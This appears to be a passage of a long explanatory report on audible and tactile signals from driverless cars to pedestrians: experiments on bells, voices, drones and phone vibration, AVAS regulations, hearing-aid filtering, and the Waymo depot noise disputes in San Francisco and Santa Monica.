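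On the quiet street, perceived safety averaged 2.00 with the voice, and the published averages imply about 1.11 with no added sound. On the loud street, the figures were 1.24 and about 0.97, so noise removed roughly two thirds of the voice's benefit. The voice's workload advantage also disappeared on the loud street, where workload was rated 6.08 with the voice and about 5.95 with no added sound.

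Perceived safety fell less with the bell, from 1.66 to 1.36. But the bell's meaning was less clear, and 15 participants said that it had little to do with traffic or that they didn't know what it meant. Overall, 19 people ranked the voice first and 14 the bell, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two on any measure.

Noise did not significantly change how participants crossed. With or without it, they took about the same time to step out, stepped out before the car had stopped about equally often, and looked at the car and its display for about the same time. Nobody was hit. Adding the bell or the voice made no significant difference to these measures either.

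The most likely reason is that everyone could see the car stopping and read its display. In the interviews, 26 of the 36 said they could cross without the added sound, although 11 of those still wanted it for confirmation or as a backup. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sighted people can manage when noise covers a sound. It doesn't show what blind pedestrians would do, because they couldn't see the light strip or the display.

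The noise was also fairly steady, with no sudden sounds. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier experiment by Tapiro and colleagues, in which people who heard shop alarms, sirens and passing cyclists accepted smaller gaps in the traffic and took longer to decide. A siren can also drown out an entire message that lasts only three quarters of a second.

### Who heard the bell and the voice?

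After the crossings, the researchers asked participants what they had been able to hear:

| Sound | Hearing participants (of 25) | Deaf or hard-of-hearing participants (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, quiet street | 25 | 9 |
| Bell, loud street | 21 | 6 |
| Voice, quiet street | 25 | 10 |
| Voice, loud street | 25 | 5 |

Only 2 of the 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants could hear both sounds on both streets. One man heard neither sound on either street, even with his hearing aids.

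These counts probably overstate how well the voice could be heard. The car repeated its message until the participant had crossed the near lane, so someone who first heard it when the car had stopped in front of her could still report hearing it. Seven participants said the voice was too quiet, and five of them could not hear it while the car was still at a distance, which the researchers put at 10 metres or more. This is consistent with the calculation that a 65 dB voice fades to about 51 dB at 10 metres.

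The researchers had tried to allow for distance by delaying the spoken message until 1.5 seconds after the car started giving way. The delay brought the loudspeaker closer to the pedestrian, but it also used up almost a third of the time a car takes to brake gently from 50 km/h.

The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret because the hearing participants had a mean age of 26 and the others 54. Older people tend to be less familiar with virtual reality and may find it harder to follow speech in noise, even with the same degree of hearing loss. The second group also had only 11 people, so one person's answer changes a percentage by nine points. The comparison between quiet and loud streets is more reliable because each participant experienced both.

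The degree of hearing loss did not reliably predict what someone could hear. One man with profound loss in both ears heard everything, while a woman with moderate loss in one ear and severe loss in the other missed the voice on the loud street. On that street, three people heard only the voice and four heard only the bell. A car that alternated the two sounds might have reached nine of the 11 people, compared with five for the voice alone and six for the bell alone, though each cycle of the message would take longer.

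### How a hearing aid can remove a bell

A hearing aid divides incoming sound into frequency bands, amplifies those its wearer hears poorly, and tries to turn down noise. Many aids distinguish speech from noise by measuring how the level in each band changes. Speech rises and falls several times a second with its syllables, while the sound of a fan or an engine is steadier, so the aid turns down bands whose level seems steady.

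A hearing aid may treat a bell's ringing note as noise because the note doesn't rise and fall like syllables. Three of the deaf or hard-of-hearing participants reported that their hearing aids had filtered out the bell, especially on the loud street. Making the bell louder might not help, because the aid may turn down a louder steady note too. Hearing aids might be less likely to filter out short, irregular pulses, but their makers use different methods, and Xu and colleagues did not record which models their participants wore or which settings were on.

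Three participants heard only part of the voice message, such as "stopped" instead of "I'm stopped", and found it confusing. The word "I'm" is short and unstressed, so it is easy to miss. A pedestrian who hears only "stop" may take it as an order and not cross, even though the car is waiting for her.

Other messages could be more dangerous if only partly heard. A pedestrian who misses the first two words of "do not cross" hears "cross" and may walk into traffic. Longer messages also give her more to miss. Colley's participants found "I'm stopping, you can cross" less demanding than "Cross", but someone who catches only the second half hears that she can cross without hearing that the car is stopping.

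A lower-pitched voice might help. Two participants suggested this, and one pointed out that people who have lost high-frequency hearing have difficulty with a high, robotic female voice. Hearing loss with age usually follows this pattern, so a lower voice could help many older pedestrians who would not call themselves hard of hearing.

Hearing aids also do little to help a pedestrian locate a car. Xu and colleagues cite a review which found that hearing aids consistently fail to improve people's ability to tell where a sound comes from, and can make it worse. A wearer may hear "I'm stopped" clearly without knowing which car has stopped.

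According to figures that Xu and colleagues quote, about 430 million people are deaf or hard of hearing, and only about one in five of those who would benefit from a hearing aid uses one. The 11 participants all used hearing technology, so the experiment may underestimate how often people with similar hearing loss would miss a car's sound, though most of them can still see the car.

### The warning sound that electric cars already make

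Japan, the European Union and the United States require electric cars to make a warning sound (AVAS) at low speed, according to VnExpress' *Nhiều nước bắt buộc ôtô điện phát âm thanh cảnh báo* (2026).

The European Union follows UNECE's Regulation 138. The American rule is NHTSA's *Standard No. 141; Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2018), from the country's road-safety regulator. Both measure the sound about 2 metres from the centre line of the car:

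| Car's movement | UN minimum, dB(A) | US minimum, dB(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | None, sound optional | 44, unless in Park |
| 10 km/h | 50 | 51 |
| 20 km/h | 56 | 57 |
| 30 km/h | None | 62 |
| Reversing | 47 | 48 |

The UN figures are for the whole sound and come from the regulation's original text. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still gave 56 dB as the minimum. The American figures are for a sound concentrated in two bands of pitch, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Carmakers in the United States can instead use four bands, with a separate minimum for each.

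Both rules require the sound to cover more than one pitch, so that if street noise masks one part, a pedestrian may still hear another. UNECE requires at least two bands, one at or below 1,600 hertz, which many people with age-related hearing loss can still hear. The American four-band sound must cover a wide range between 315 and 5,000 hertz.

Regulators have changed the UN rule several times, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An early set of amendments banned the switch that let drivers pause the sound, and a further set has applied since January 2025. A clarification dated September 2025 applies the maximum of 75 dB(A) to standing and reversing cars as well as those driving forward. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a 2024 European Commission proposal to require the sound up to 30 km/h and prohibit it above that speed. The proposal would raise the minimum levels at low speed and lower the maximum ones.

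GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 2 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes an annex on how to test driverless cars, including definitions for cars that can drive equally well in either direction and so have no fixed front. The UN's noise working group adopted the text in September 2025 and sent it for a vote in 2026.

A legal requirement for warning sounds helps only if the equipment works. In August 2026 Chery recalled Omoda E5 electric cars in New Zealand because the warning sound was not activated on the 2025 and 2026 models (EVs and Beyond, *Omoda E5 recalled over silent pedestrian warning*, 2026). The rules also leave out some quiet vehicles. UNECE's rule covers cars, vans, lorries and buses but not electric scooters. *Evaluation of auditory alerting systems for safe electric scooter operations* (Walton, Torija and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of scooter warning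 sounds with 88 people from four European countries.

### What can the warning sound tell a pedestrian?

A pedestrian can tell from the AVAS that a vehicle is nearby, roughly where it is, and whether it is speeding up or slowing down. To signal changes in speed, UNECE requires at least one tone to shift in pitch by an average of 0.8% for every 1 km/h between 5 and 20 km/h. The total shift is 12%, or about two semitones, the same as the step from "Happy" to "birth" in "Happy Birthday". A car braking gently from 20 to 5 km/h produces this shift in 1.4 seconds.

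The American rule instead requires the volume to rise by at least 3 dB between standing still and 10 km/h, and again for each further 10 km/h, up to 30 km/h. Volume is a weak cue to speed when the car is also getting closer. If a car slows from 20 to 10 km/h while its distance from the pedestrian halves, the lower speed makes it 3 dB quieter but the shorter distance makes it 6 dB louder, so the pedestrian hears it getting louder as it slows down.

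A pedestrian can't tell from either cue that the car has detected her or why it is slowing. American cars, unlike European ones, must keep making a sound after they stop. But at 44 dB from 2 metres away, that sound is 14 dB below the average noise on Xu's quiet street, so a pedestrian might not hear it.

People may miss even a fairly loud warning sound. Xu and colleagues used one that averaged 64 dB, 8 dB above the UN minimum for a car at 20 km/h. Only 20 of the 36 participants, including 14 of the 25 with normal or near-normal hearing, said they could clearly hear the tyres and the hum. Five more thought they might have heard them but could not separate them from the background. The AVAS can help pedestrians notice an electric car on a quiet side street, but it is a poor way to tell them that the car is giving way on a busy road.

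### Headphones

Headphones make a car's sound signal harder to hear because they block some of the sound from outside and play other sounds directly into the ear.

Blocking outside sound has a limited effect on whether a pedestrian can hear the signal, because it weakens the street noise too. Suppose close-fitting earphones cut outside sound by 20 dB. The 65 dB voice reaches the pedestrian at 45 dB and the 58 dB street noise at 38 dB, so the voice is still 7 dB stronger. With nothing playing, she can probably hear it. If she plays music at 70 dB, the earphones don't weaken the music, and it is 25 dB stronger than the voice.

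Noise-cancelling headphones work best on steady, low-pitched sound, so they are likely to block tyre rumble and the hum of an electric car more than they block a spoken message. Some models have a setting that uses microphones to let outside sound through, which could restore the signal if the wearer turns it on and keeps the music low.

Accident reports suggest that some pedestrians wearing headphones miss warnings. A 2012 review by Richard Lichenstein and his colleagues covered 116 cases in the United States between 2004 and 2011 in which pedestrians wearing headphones were killed or injured. Trains were involved in 55% of cases, and the reports mentioned a warning before the collision, such as a horn, in 29% of cases. A train horn is far louder than any sound a driverless car would use to signal that it is stopping.

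These cases don't show how much headphones increase the risk. The researchers found many of them in news reports, which are more likely to cover dramatic deaths, and had no figures for how many people wore headphones and crossed safely. Some victims may also have been distracted by the music rather than unable to hear the warning.

A 2012 experiment by David Schwebel and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They randomly assigned 138 students to cross a virtual street while listening to music, texting, talking on the phone or doing none of these. Those listening to music were more likely to be hit than the undistracted group. They also looked away from the street more, so blocked hearing was probably not the only cause. But when Larue and colleagues gave people a word task through earphones at a railway crossing, they checked for trains almost as often as undistracted people did. Answering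 questions differs from choosing and enjoying music, and the two experiments took place in very different settings.

A car cannot easily detect whether a pedestrian is wearing small earphones, and even if it could, a louder spoken message would disturb everyone else on the pavement. A message sent to the pedestrian's phone could pause the music and play through the earphones at an audible volume. It would have to arrive in time, and the pedestrian would still need to know which car sent it.

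## Why are vehicle sounds disliked and misunderstood?

A pedestrian who hears a car's signal clearly may still dislike it, misread it, or not know which car made it or whom it is for. Replacing an ugly hum with a pleasant bell won't help a pedestrian who mistakes the bell for a warning or hears it while four cars are approaching.

### A bell, a hum and a light

In *Multi-Modal eHMIs* (2024), Dey, Senan and colleagues compared light and sound by showing videos of an approaching car to 29 university students and staff. Participants stood sideways to a large screen, as if at a kerb with the road stretching away to their left. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how willing they were to cross at each moment.

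The car had three ways to signal that it was giving way:

- **Light:** a cyan band on the bumper glowed steadily while the car drove and pulsed when it was going to stop.
- **Bell:** the car made no added sound while driving, then rang a bell about every 1.3 seconds when it was going to stop.
- **Drone:** a low hum stayed at the same pitch while the car drove and fell as it slowed down.

Participants saw the car with each signal alone, with every combination and with none, which made eight versions. In each version, the car approached at 50 km/h and then either stopped, drove past at the same speed, or slowed to 20 km/h and kept going. Each participant saw every version do each of these twice, for a total of 48 videos.

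In trials where the car stopped, participants were more willing to cross with any of the signals than with none. The difference became significant about six seconds before the car came to rest, roughly when it started to brake. Willingness to cross did not differ significantly between the light, the bell, the drone and their combinations at any point in the approach.

Opinions differed much more. These are the numbers of participants who volunteered a view in the interviews:

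| Signal | Liked it | Disliked it or had trouble with it | Typical comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 7 | "Warm and welcoming"; hard to tell whether it was blinking |
| Bell | 12 | 5 | "Charming"; like an alarm or a level crossing |
| Drone | 9 | 13 | "Intuitive"; "ominous" |
| All three together | 3 | 14 | "Very clear"; "chaotic" |

On average, participants ranked the bell first, the light second and the drone third, but this order was not statistically significant.

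The claim that people dislike vehicle sounds is too broad. More than twice as many people liked the bell as disliked it, and those who disliked a sound could still use it. A designer can probably choose the more pleasant of two sounds without making the signal much less effective.

With only 29 participants, the study may have missed moderate differences, because the researchers made 28 comparisons and set a strict threshold for each. The drone alone, for example, took about a second longer than the bell or the light to produce a significant improvement over no signal. This is probably because its pitch could fall only once the car was slowing down, while the light began to pulse 15 metres before the car braked.

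People can also dislike a signal that is useful. When the car slowed to 20 km/h and kept going without a signal, many participants became more willing to cross, then abruptly changed their minds. Only the version that combined all three signals differed significantly from no signal, and 14 people had found that version unpleasant.

The experiment could not test whether people would understand the sounds unaided, because the researchers explained each one beforehand and told participants they could always trust it. Participants also heard one car at a time in a quiet room, so they never had to work out which car was ringing. They listened for about an hour, so the experiment could not show how people would react to hearing the same bell outside their bedroom every night.

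### One bell, several meanings

Even with an explanation, some of Dey's participants had trouble with the bell. One had to remind herself that it meant the car was stopping. Others felt it was rushing them across or telling them to get out of the way.

Researchers have given bells conflicting meanings too. The bell in Dey's study meant the car was stopping, but in an earlier study by Böckle and colleagues, which Dey and colleagues summarise, it meant the car was about to start. A pedestrian who had learnt the first meaning could step out just as a car using the second pulled away.

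In *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction*, Pelikan and Jung (2023) used bells to move people out of the path of driverless shuttle buses. They tested 12 sounds in ordinary traffic in Linköping, Sweden. The buses braked whenever someone came too close, often when a human driver would have kept going, and the researchers hoped a sound would persuade people to keep their distance. They taped a loudspeaker to the front of a bus, and a researcher or the safety driver on board triggered the sounds from a phone.

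The researchers first tried hums. Low hums were hard to hear among the low-pitched noise of buildings and other vehicles, and the safety driver worried that a high one would scare passengers away. Sounds that seemed too loud in an office could also be barely noticeable on a busy road.

Pelikan and Jung next tried the tune of "The Wheels on the Bus". Cyclists moved aside early, and some smiled or waved. But the tune also attracted people. A child got off a bike to dance on the pavement, and a mother stopped the bus to ask where it was going. The researchers suggest that the tune worked partly because it reminded Swedes of ice cream vans, which also move slowly and play music. In a country without musical ice cream vans, people might respond differently.

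Bells and horns were better at getting people to move. In one recording, three pedestrians stood in the path of the bus. When the safety driver first rang the bell, one took a small step and another began to turn round. As he rang faster and more insistently, they moved a few steps at a time until the bus could pass. A horn and a rising saxophone riff had similar effects when he repeated them while people were still in the way. The same sound could make one person stop and another move, depending on where they were.

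However, the researchers selected revealing episodes and did not count how often each sound worked. A person also chose the moment for every ring, and a computer might choose worse moments.

The drone's falling pitch can be confused with the Doppler effect, the drop in pitch people hear when an ordinary car drives past. Sound waves bunch up in front of a moving car, so a pedestrian hears a higher pitch as it approaches and a lower one as it leaves. Eight of Dey's 29 participants were unsure whether the falling pitch meant that the car was giving way or was just a result of its movement.

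The drone's falling pitch differs in principle from that of a passing car. When a car passes at a steady 50 km/h, its pitch falls by about 8%, nearly all of it in the last few metres before the pedestrian and the first few after. The drone's pitch fell by more than half as the car stopped, and it began to fall when the car was still 45 metres away. A pedestrian could learn to recognise this, but she would have to unlearn a lifelong habit of associating falling pitch with a car going by.

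An artificial motor sound can still help when it matches what the pedestrian sees. In *Sound Decisions*, Moore, Currano and Sirkin tested one in real traffic on a car with a hidden driver. According to Dey and colleagues, pedestrians understood more clearly what the car would do when they could hear its speed. This is compatible with the failure of hums in Linköping, because a steady hum gives a cyclist no reason to move aside, while a hum that falls as a car slows confirms a visible change.

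### Speech, horns and music

A spoken message can tell pedestrians explicitly what a car is signalling. In Deb, Strawderman and Carruth's *Investigating pedestrian suggestions for external features on fully autonomous vehicles* (2018), 30 people crossed a virtual street in front of a driverless car that used one of four visual or four audible features. Of the sounds, which included a horn and music, they preferred a voice saying "safe to cross". The least popular options were a car with no signal and one with a smiley face but no sound.

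Liking the voice did not make people cross sooner or faster. Compared with no signal, people walked faster only when the car beeped, and more slowly when it played music or spoke. This may be because a beep sounds like an order to hurry, while speech takes time to listen to. The visual features did much more than the sounds to make people willing to start crossing.

The car in this experiment always stopped, so a participant who misunderstood every sound could still have crossed safely. The results therefore show which sounds people liked and how they walked, but not which sounds they understood.

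Other comparisons of speech with nonverbal sounds conflict. Dey and colleagues cite a study by Hudson and colleagues in which people clearly preferred a spoken "safe to cross" and music was ineffective, and another experiment by Deb's group in which people generally preferred a loud sound to a spoken announcement. Blind and partially sighted people in Colley's workshop chose speech. It is probably the best choice for anyone who cannot see what the car is doing, but the case for it is weaker for sighted pedestrians.

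Spoken messages also don't work for people who don't know the language. A car in Brussels would have to give each message in at least French and Dutch, which doubles its length, and many visitors would understand neither. Like other instructions to pedestrians, "safe to cross" can mislead even people who understand it, because a vehicle in the next lane may not stop.

The tone of a spoken message can also change its meaning. A driver who shouts "I'm stopping!" sounds as if something has gone wrong, and a pedestrian might jump back. A soft, friendly voice avoids this but is easier to miss, and it may irritate a pedestrian who hears it from every car on her way to work.

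### Which car made the sound?

One of Dey's participants asked, "How do I know it's the bell from that particular car?" Pedestrians can see which car a lamp is attached to, but in traffic they have to work out where a sound is coming from to know which car made it.

A pedestrian locates a sound mainly by comparing what reaches her two ears. A sound from the left arrives at her left ear up to about 0.65 milliseconds earlier, and it is louder there because her head shields the right ear. The timing difference is most useful for low-pitched sounds and the loudness difference for high-pitched ones. Neither reliably distinguishes front from back, so for that she relies on the way her outer ears alter high-pitched sounds, or she turns her head and listens for the change.

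A petrol engine is fairly easy to locate by ear because it produces a wide range of pitches. A single tone provides fewer clues to its location, and a very low hum provides fewer still. The lowest notes in Dey's droning sound had wavelengths of 4 to 8 metres. Sound waves that long bend round a person's head, so they are almost equally loud at both ears.

Pedestrians waiting to cross are also badly placed to locate cars by ear, because they face across the road and the traffic is at their sides. People judge a sound's direction best when it comes from straight ahead, where they can detect a shift of 1 or 2 degrees in good conditions. They rely partly on the difference in when the sound reaches each ear. That difference changes by about 0.09 milliseconds when a source moves 10 degrees from straight ahead, but by only about 0.05 milliseconds when it moves the same amount near the listener's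 side.

Suppose two cars are approaching a pedestrian from the left, 20 and 30 metres away, on a path that passes 3 metres in front of her. Their directions differ by less than 3 degrees, so she probably can't tell by ear which one is ringing. If the farther car were on the right instead, she could tell easily.

Pedestrians cannot reliably judge a car's distance by its loudness, because a quiet car nearby can sound like a loud one further away. Echoes can also mislead them about direction. The brain normally judges direction from the first sound to arrive, which usually comes straight from the source. If a parked van blocks the direct path, the first strong sound may be an echo from a building across the street, and a pedestrian may look the wrong way.

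Pedestrians may also struggle to tell apart several cars that make the same sound. The brain attributes sounds to one source when they start together, have related pitches and change together, which is why the many tones of a violin sound like one instrument. Two cars of the same model moving at the same speed may sound so alike that a pedestrian hears only one car, perhaps located between them. She may then let one car pass and step in front of the other.

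Leon Müller, Jens Forssén and Wolfgang Kropp of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested how well people can locate vehicles by sound in a 2025 listening experiment with 52 people and 24 hidden loudspeakers. Participants had to locate one, two or three stationary vehicles that made either the sound of a petrol car or one of three artificial warning sounds. When there were several vehicles, participants failed to locate them much more often with the artificial sounds than with engine noise. A sound made of two tones was the hardest to locate. A richer mixture of tones and a band of noise were both easier, but neither matched engine noise when there were several vehicles.

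The United Nations rule on warning sounds requires sound in at least two frequency bands, so two tones can be enough to satisfy it. A carmaker could therefore meet the rule with a sound that people can hear but have trouble locating. Adding more frequencies would make cars easier to locate, and so would giving them slightly different sounds. But if every company invents its own sound, pedestrians have more sounds to learn.

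Even a pedestrian who locates the right car may not know whom it is addressing, since everyone within earshot hears the bell.

### Horns in a car park and beepers near bedrooms

People near the depots of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, have had to listen to signals not meant for them. In the summer of 2024, the company began parking idle taxis in a lot beside homes in San Francisco. The Star's *Endless honking of Waymo's driverless taxis wakes a neighbourhood* (2024) reports that one resident, Sophia Tung, began waking before dawn to honking as the cars moved in and out of each other's paths. The New York Sun's *San Francisco Residents Fed Up With Self-Driving Cars That Won't Stop Honking* reports that the software made the cars honk when they approached other cars.

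A horn may prevent a collision when a human driver is backing out of a parking space, but in a car park full of driverless cars there was no driver to hear it. Waymo made two software changes that stopped its robotaxis from honking for a while, and offered residents ice cream. On 19 August a Waymo executive apologised to the San Francisco residents on a livestream that showed the car park, as Pena (2024) reports in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*.

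A longer dispute began in Santa Monica, California, in November 2024, when Waymo started charging cars at two lots on Broadway. Residents soon reported humming, the beeps of reversing cars and workers talking at night, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*. In a court declaration quoted by MyNewsLA, one mother said noise from the cars and workers woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week.

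*Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Santa Monica's city council voted unanimously in November 2025 to order Waymo's charging provider to close the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Waymo sued the city in December and denied that there was a public nuisance. According to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, Waymo said it had hired more staff, put up barriers against noise and light, changed how the cars behaved, and updated their software to lower the volume and pitch of the noise.

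On 27 July 2026 a judge ordered Waymo to stop using the lots overnight until the trial. He accepted that the company had tried to reduce the disturbance but found no evidence that its efforts had been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance" (Casuso's *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*, 2026). An appeal court suspended the order on 14 August (City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction*, 2026). By mid-September a court had overturned the order, and the nuisance case was heading for trial (Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, 2026).

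The case is only partly about signals, since residents also objected to lights, traffic and voices. Tran and colleagues note that the law requires reversing beeps, so Waymo could not turn them off. But it could probably have arranged the lots so that cars rarely needed to reverse.

In the United States, a reversing electric car must make a sound of at least 48 decibels at 2 metres. In the open, that would fade to about 28 decibels at 20 metres, about as quiet as a bedroom at night. Either the cars were much louder than the minimum, or their surroundings made the noise worse. Court papers describe vehicle sounds that "echo off buildings along the alleys like a canyon".

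Repetition matters too. If 30 cars each reversed twice between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., residents would hear beeping about every seven minutes.

### Who should have to listen?

Most people who hear a car's signal don't need it. A resident in bed has no use for a reversing beep, and most sighted pedestrians in Xu's experiment said they could cross without the bell or the voice. But a blind pedestrian may have no other way of knowing whether a silent electric car is approaching or has stopped.

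Losing sleep several nights a week is a real harm, and it affects many people around a busy depot. But a blind pedestrian who doesn't hear a car could die. Deciding by majority preference would be unfair, because people who would prefer a quieter street will always outnumber blind people.

In the San Francisco and Santa Monica disputes, the worst noise came from private lots at night, where the sounds could warn only staff and other cars. Waymo could make those lots quieter without making its cars harder to hear on public streets. The alleys beside the Santa Monica lots are a harder case because people may walk there.

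Dey and colleagues argue that designers can add sound on public streets for people who need it, because it didn't make the signals less effective for people who see and hear well. Their results support this for crossing decisions. But they had no blind participants, so they could not show that blind people would benefit from those particular sounds. The drone would be a poor choice if blind people had trouble locating it.

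### Aimed, quieter and occasional sounds

Carmakers have proposed aiming the sound at the person who needs it. Tran and colleagues mention a Kia Niro concept with directed warning sounds and Volvo's 360c, which would use directional ultrasound. An ultrasonic loudspeaker can emit two tones too high for people to hear, for example at 40,000 and 41,000 hertz. These interact in the air and produce an audible tone at the difference between their frequencies, 1,000 hertz. The beam stays narrow because ultrasound has such short wavelengths.

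A sound beam 10 degrees wide would be about 5 metres across at 30 metres, wide enough to cover everyone at a bus stop. At 10 metres it would be less than 2 metres across and could pick out one person, but by then a car would usually have almost stopped. The beam can also bounce off a wall and seem to come from there. Ultrasonic loudspeakers produce low notes poorly, and those are the notes many older people hear best.

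A more basic weakness is that the car has to locate the pedestrian to aim the beam. If its sensors miss a blind man behind a parked van, the beam will miss him too, whereas he might have heard an ordinary loudspeaker.

Making the sound quieter at night is simpler. In Xu's experiment, the voice was 7 decibels above the 58-decibel street noise when the car was 2 metres away. If the noise fell to 40 decibels at night, the voice could be 18 decibels quieter and keep the same margin. To most people, it would sound less than a third as loud. But someone with hearing loss may be unable to hear such a quiet voice even in silence. A quieter sound is also no easier to understand or to connect to a particular car.

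The third proposal is to make a sound only when someone is near. Pelikan and Jung settled on this early in their tests, and played sounds only when a person was in the bus's lane or otherwise close to it. This cuts unnecessary noise and makes it clearer whom the sound is for. It also reduces the number of cars sounding at once, because cars with nobody nearby stay silent.

Whether this is safe depends on what a pedestrian concludes from silence. One of Dey's participants understood the bell to mean "if you don't hear anything, don't cross". A pedestrian who follows that rule loses only some time if the car fails to detect her and the bell stays silent. But a blind pedestrian on a street without traffic lights takes silence to mean that no car is coming. If a car makes no sound until it detects him and its sensors fail, he may think the street is clear as the car approaches.

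A driverless car can therefore safely reserve the message "I'm stopping" for when it has detected someone, but it needs to make a continuous sound whenever it is moving slowly on a public street. That sound should be more like an engine than a pair of tones, so that people can locate it. It need not be loud on a quiet street. A pedestrian's own phone could deliver the "I'm stopping" message without disturbing anyone else.

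## Why is phone vibration unreliable?

A phone's vibration can reach a pedestrian who is looking away from the car and cannot hear it. But she may not feel the vibration or know what it means, two problems that Mahadevan's participants raised. On a real street, the vibration also has to come at the right moment, which requires accurate data on where she is and what the car will do.

### How skin detects a buzz

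A phone vibrates when a small motor inside it shakes or spins a weight. People feel this mainly through Pacinian corpuscles, pressure sensors deep in the skin that respond to vibration above about 100 hertz. Hairy skin has fewer of them than the smooth skin of the palms and fingers (*Integrating Tactile Feedback Technologies Into Home-Based Telerehabilitation*). People are most sensitive to vibration at about 250 hertz (*Vibrotactile display design*). In *Cognitive and Physical Activities Impair Perception of Smartphone Vibrations*, Yoshida, Kiernan and colleagues (2023) found that an iPhone 11's vibration peaked near that frequency, at 230 hertz.

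However, the movement is tiny. At the strongest setting in those tests, which was well below the phone's maximum, the acceleration near the motor was 0.15 g. At 230 hertz, that means the case moved less than a thousandth of a millimetre in each direction. The vibration was only a fifth as strong under the index finger, which was further from the motor.

People feel a phone's small vibrations well when they hold it in their hand. A loose pocket lining absorbs some of the vibration, and a wallet between the phone and the leg absorbs more. In a handbag, the phone mostly shakes the items touching it.

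Walking makes a phone's vibration harder to feel. Each step jolts the leg and rubs cloth against the skin, which stimulates some of the same sensors that detect the vibration. The nervous system also weakens touch signals from a moving limb. *Detecting Vibrations Across the Body in Mobile Contexts* (Karuei, MacLean and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment in which a stimulus on the forearm had to be 50% stronger for people to detect it while the arm was moving, whether they moved it themselves or someone else did.

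### How often do people miss a vibration?

Someone holding her phone will probably feel it vibrate. Yoshida and colleagues asked 24 people to hold an iPhone and press a button whenever it vibrated. They did this while sitting and while walking on a treadmill, with and without a memory task. The vibration strength they could detect half the time rose 25%, from 0.142 on the phone's scale when they sat without the task to 0.178 when they walked and did the task. The scale goes up to 1, so a full-strength vibration would still be far stronger than that.

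The results are worse for other parts of the body. In *Vibration Perception in Mobile Contexts* (Karuei, Foley-Fisher and colleagues, 2010), 16 people wore small motors on seven areas of the body, including the wrists, thighs and feet. The motors gave half-second pulses at five strengths. Participants noticed 73.9% of the pulses when sitting but only 54.4% when walking on a treadmill.

The thigh, where a phone in a front trouser pocket rests, was the least sensitive site, and walking affected it more than any other site. The wrist was the most sensitive. The published statistics imply that if people noticed a pulse half the time on the thigh, they would notice the same pulse about 95% of the time on the wrist.

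The researchers deliberately included pulses that were hard to feel, so these figures don't measure how often people miss a phone's vibration. In the fuller 2011 report, Karuei and colleagues found that participants noticed at least 98% of the strongest pulses, so people can feel a powerful enough motor while walking. But the researchers had taped the motors to bare skin, and the participants walked at an average of only 2.4 km/h, about half normal walking pace. A phone behind a pocket lining would feel more like one of the weaker pulses.

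In the 2011 report, participants who had to count how often a block on a screen hit the walls of a virtual room noticed as many vibrations as those with nothing to watch, though they responded more slowly. This suggests that pedestrians who miss a light because they are looking at something else could still notice a vibration.

### Where do people carry their phones?

Most people do not hold their phone while walking. In *Phoneprioception*, Wiese, Saponas and Brush (2013) asked 693 people, nearly all in the United States, where they kept their phone when walking. Participants could name several places. Trouser pockets made up 50% of the answers, purses and other bags 22%, the hand 14%, and jacket or shirt pockets 9%.

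Cui, Chipchase and Ichikawa (2007), in *A Cross Culture Study on Phone Carrying and Physical Personalization*, report street interviews with 1,549 people in 11 cities, including Helsinki, Delhi and Kampala. They asked where people carried their phones and whether they noticed incoming calls and messages:

| Where the phone was | Women | Men | Women there who always noticed | Men there who always noticed |
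|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 61% | 10% | 49% | 52% |
| Trouser or skirt pocket | 16% | 60% | 76% | 71% |
| Hand | 9% | 3% | 73% | 82% |

People judged their own attentiveness and may never have realised that they missed some calls. Many of the phones probably rang as well as vibrating, and a call lasts many seconds, so people would notice a single short buzz less often than the table suggests. The interviews took place between 2003 and 2006, and habits may have changed since then, but a phone in a handbag is no easier to feel now.

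Women would miss more vibrations than men because more of them carry the phone in a bag. Blind pedestrians may also miss more, because one hand is already holding a cane or a guide dog's harness. People who read their phones as they walk are the most likely to feel a vibration, and they are also among the most likely to miss a light on the car.

A device worn on the wrist avoids much of this problem. *Investigation of suitable body parts for wearable vibration feedback in walking navigation* reports that the ear, wrist, finger, neck and foot were the most sensitive places in tests that included walking outside the laboratory. The foot did badly in Karuei's treadmill tests, but the wrist did well in both sets of tests. The wrist was also the best place for telling vibration patterns and strengths apart in *Perception Accuracy of a Multi-Channel Tactile Feedback System for Assistive Technology*.

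### What does one buzz mean?

A single buzz doesn't tell a pedestrian whether it is a warning about a car or an ordinary notification. Many people receive 50 or more notifications a day. If a woman gets 60 notifications and four car warnings in a day, only one buzz in 16 concerns a car, so she will usually be right to assume that it is a notification and leave the phone in her pocket.

A pedestrian may also feel buzzes that never happened. In a survey reported in Popular Science's *Why It Feels Like Your Phone Is Vibrating In Your Pocket*, 80% of respondents had felt these phantom vibrations, and PsyBlog's *90% Have Experienced Phantom Vibration Syndrome* gives a higher figure. The researcher Robert Rosenberg, whom PsyBlog quotes, says people grow so used to expecting calls that they mistake a rustling trouser leg or a twitching muscle for a vibrating phone. Trouser legs rustle most when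 people walk, so phantom buzzes could well occur on the way to a crossing.

A distinctive vibration pattern would help pedestrians tell a warning from a text message. *OmniVib* (2015) presents patterns that trace shapes, such as an L, across the palm, arm, thigh or waist. Tracing a shape takes several motors, but an ordinary phone has one, so it can vary only the rhythm and strength of its buzz.

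People need time to recognise a vibration rhythm. Karuei and colleagues describe a vibrating belt, built by other researchers, that guided people to a destination. Wearers who were walking often failed to recognise pulses less than half a second apart, and stopped to work out what they had felt. Three pulses half a second apart take at least a second, about as long as it takes to recognise a slowly blinking light.

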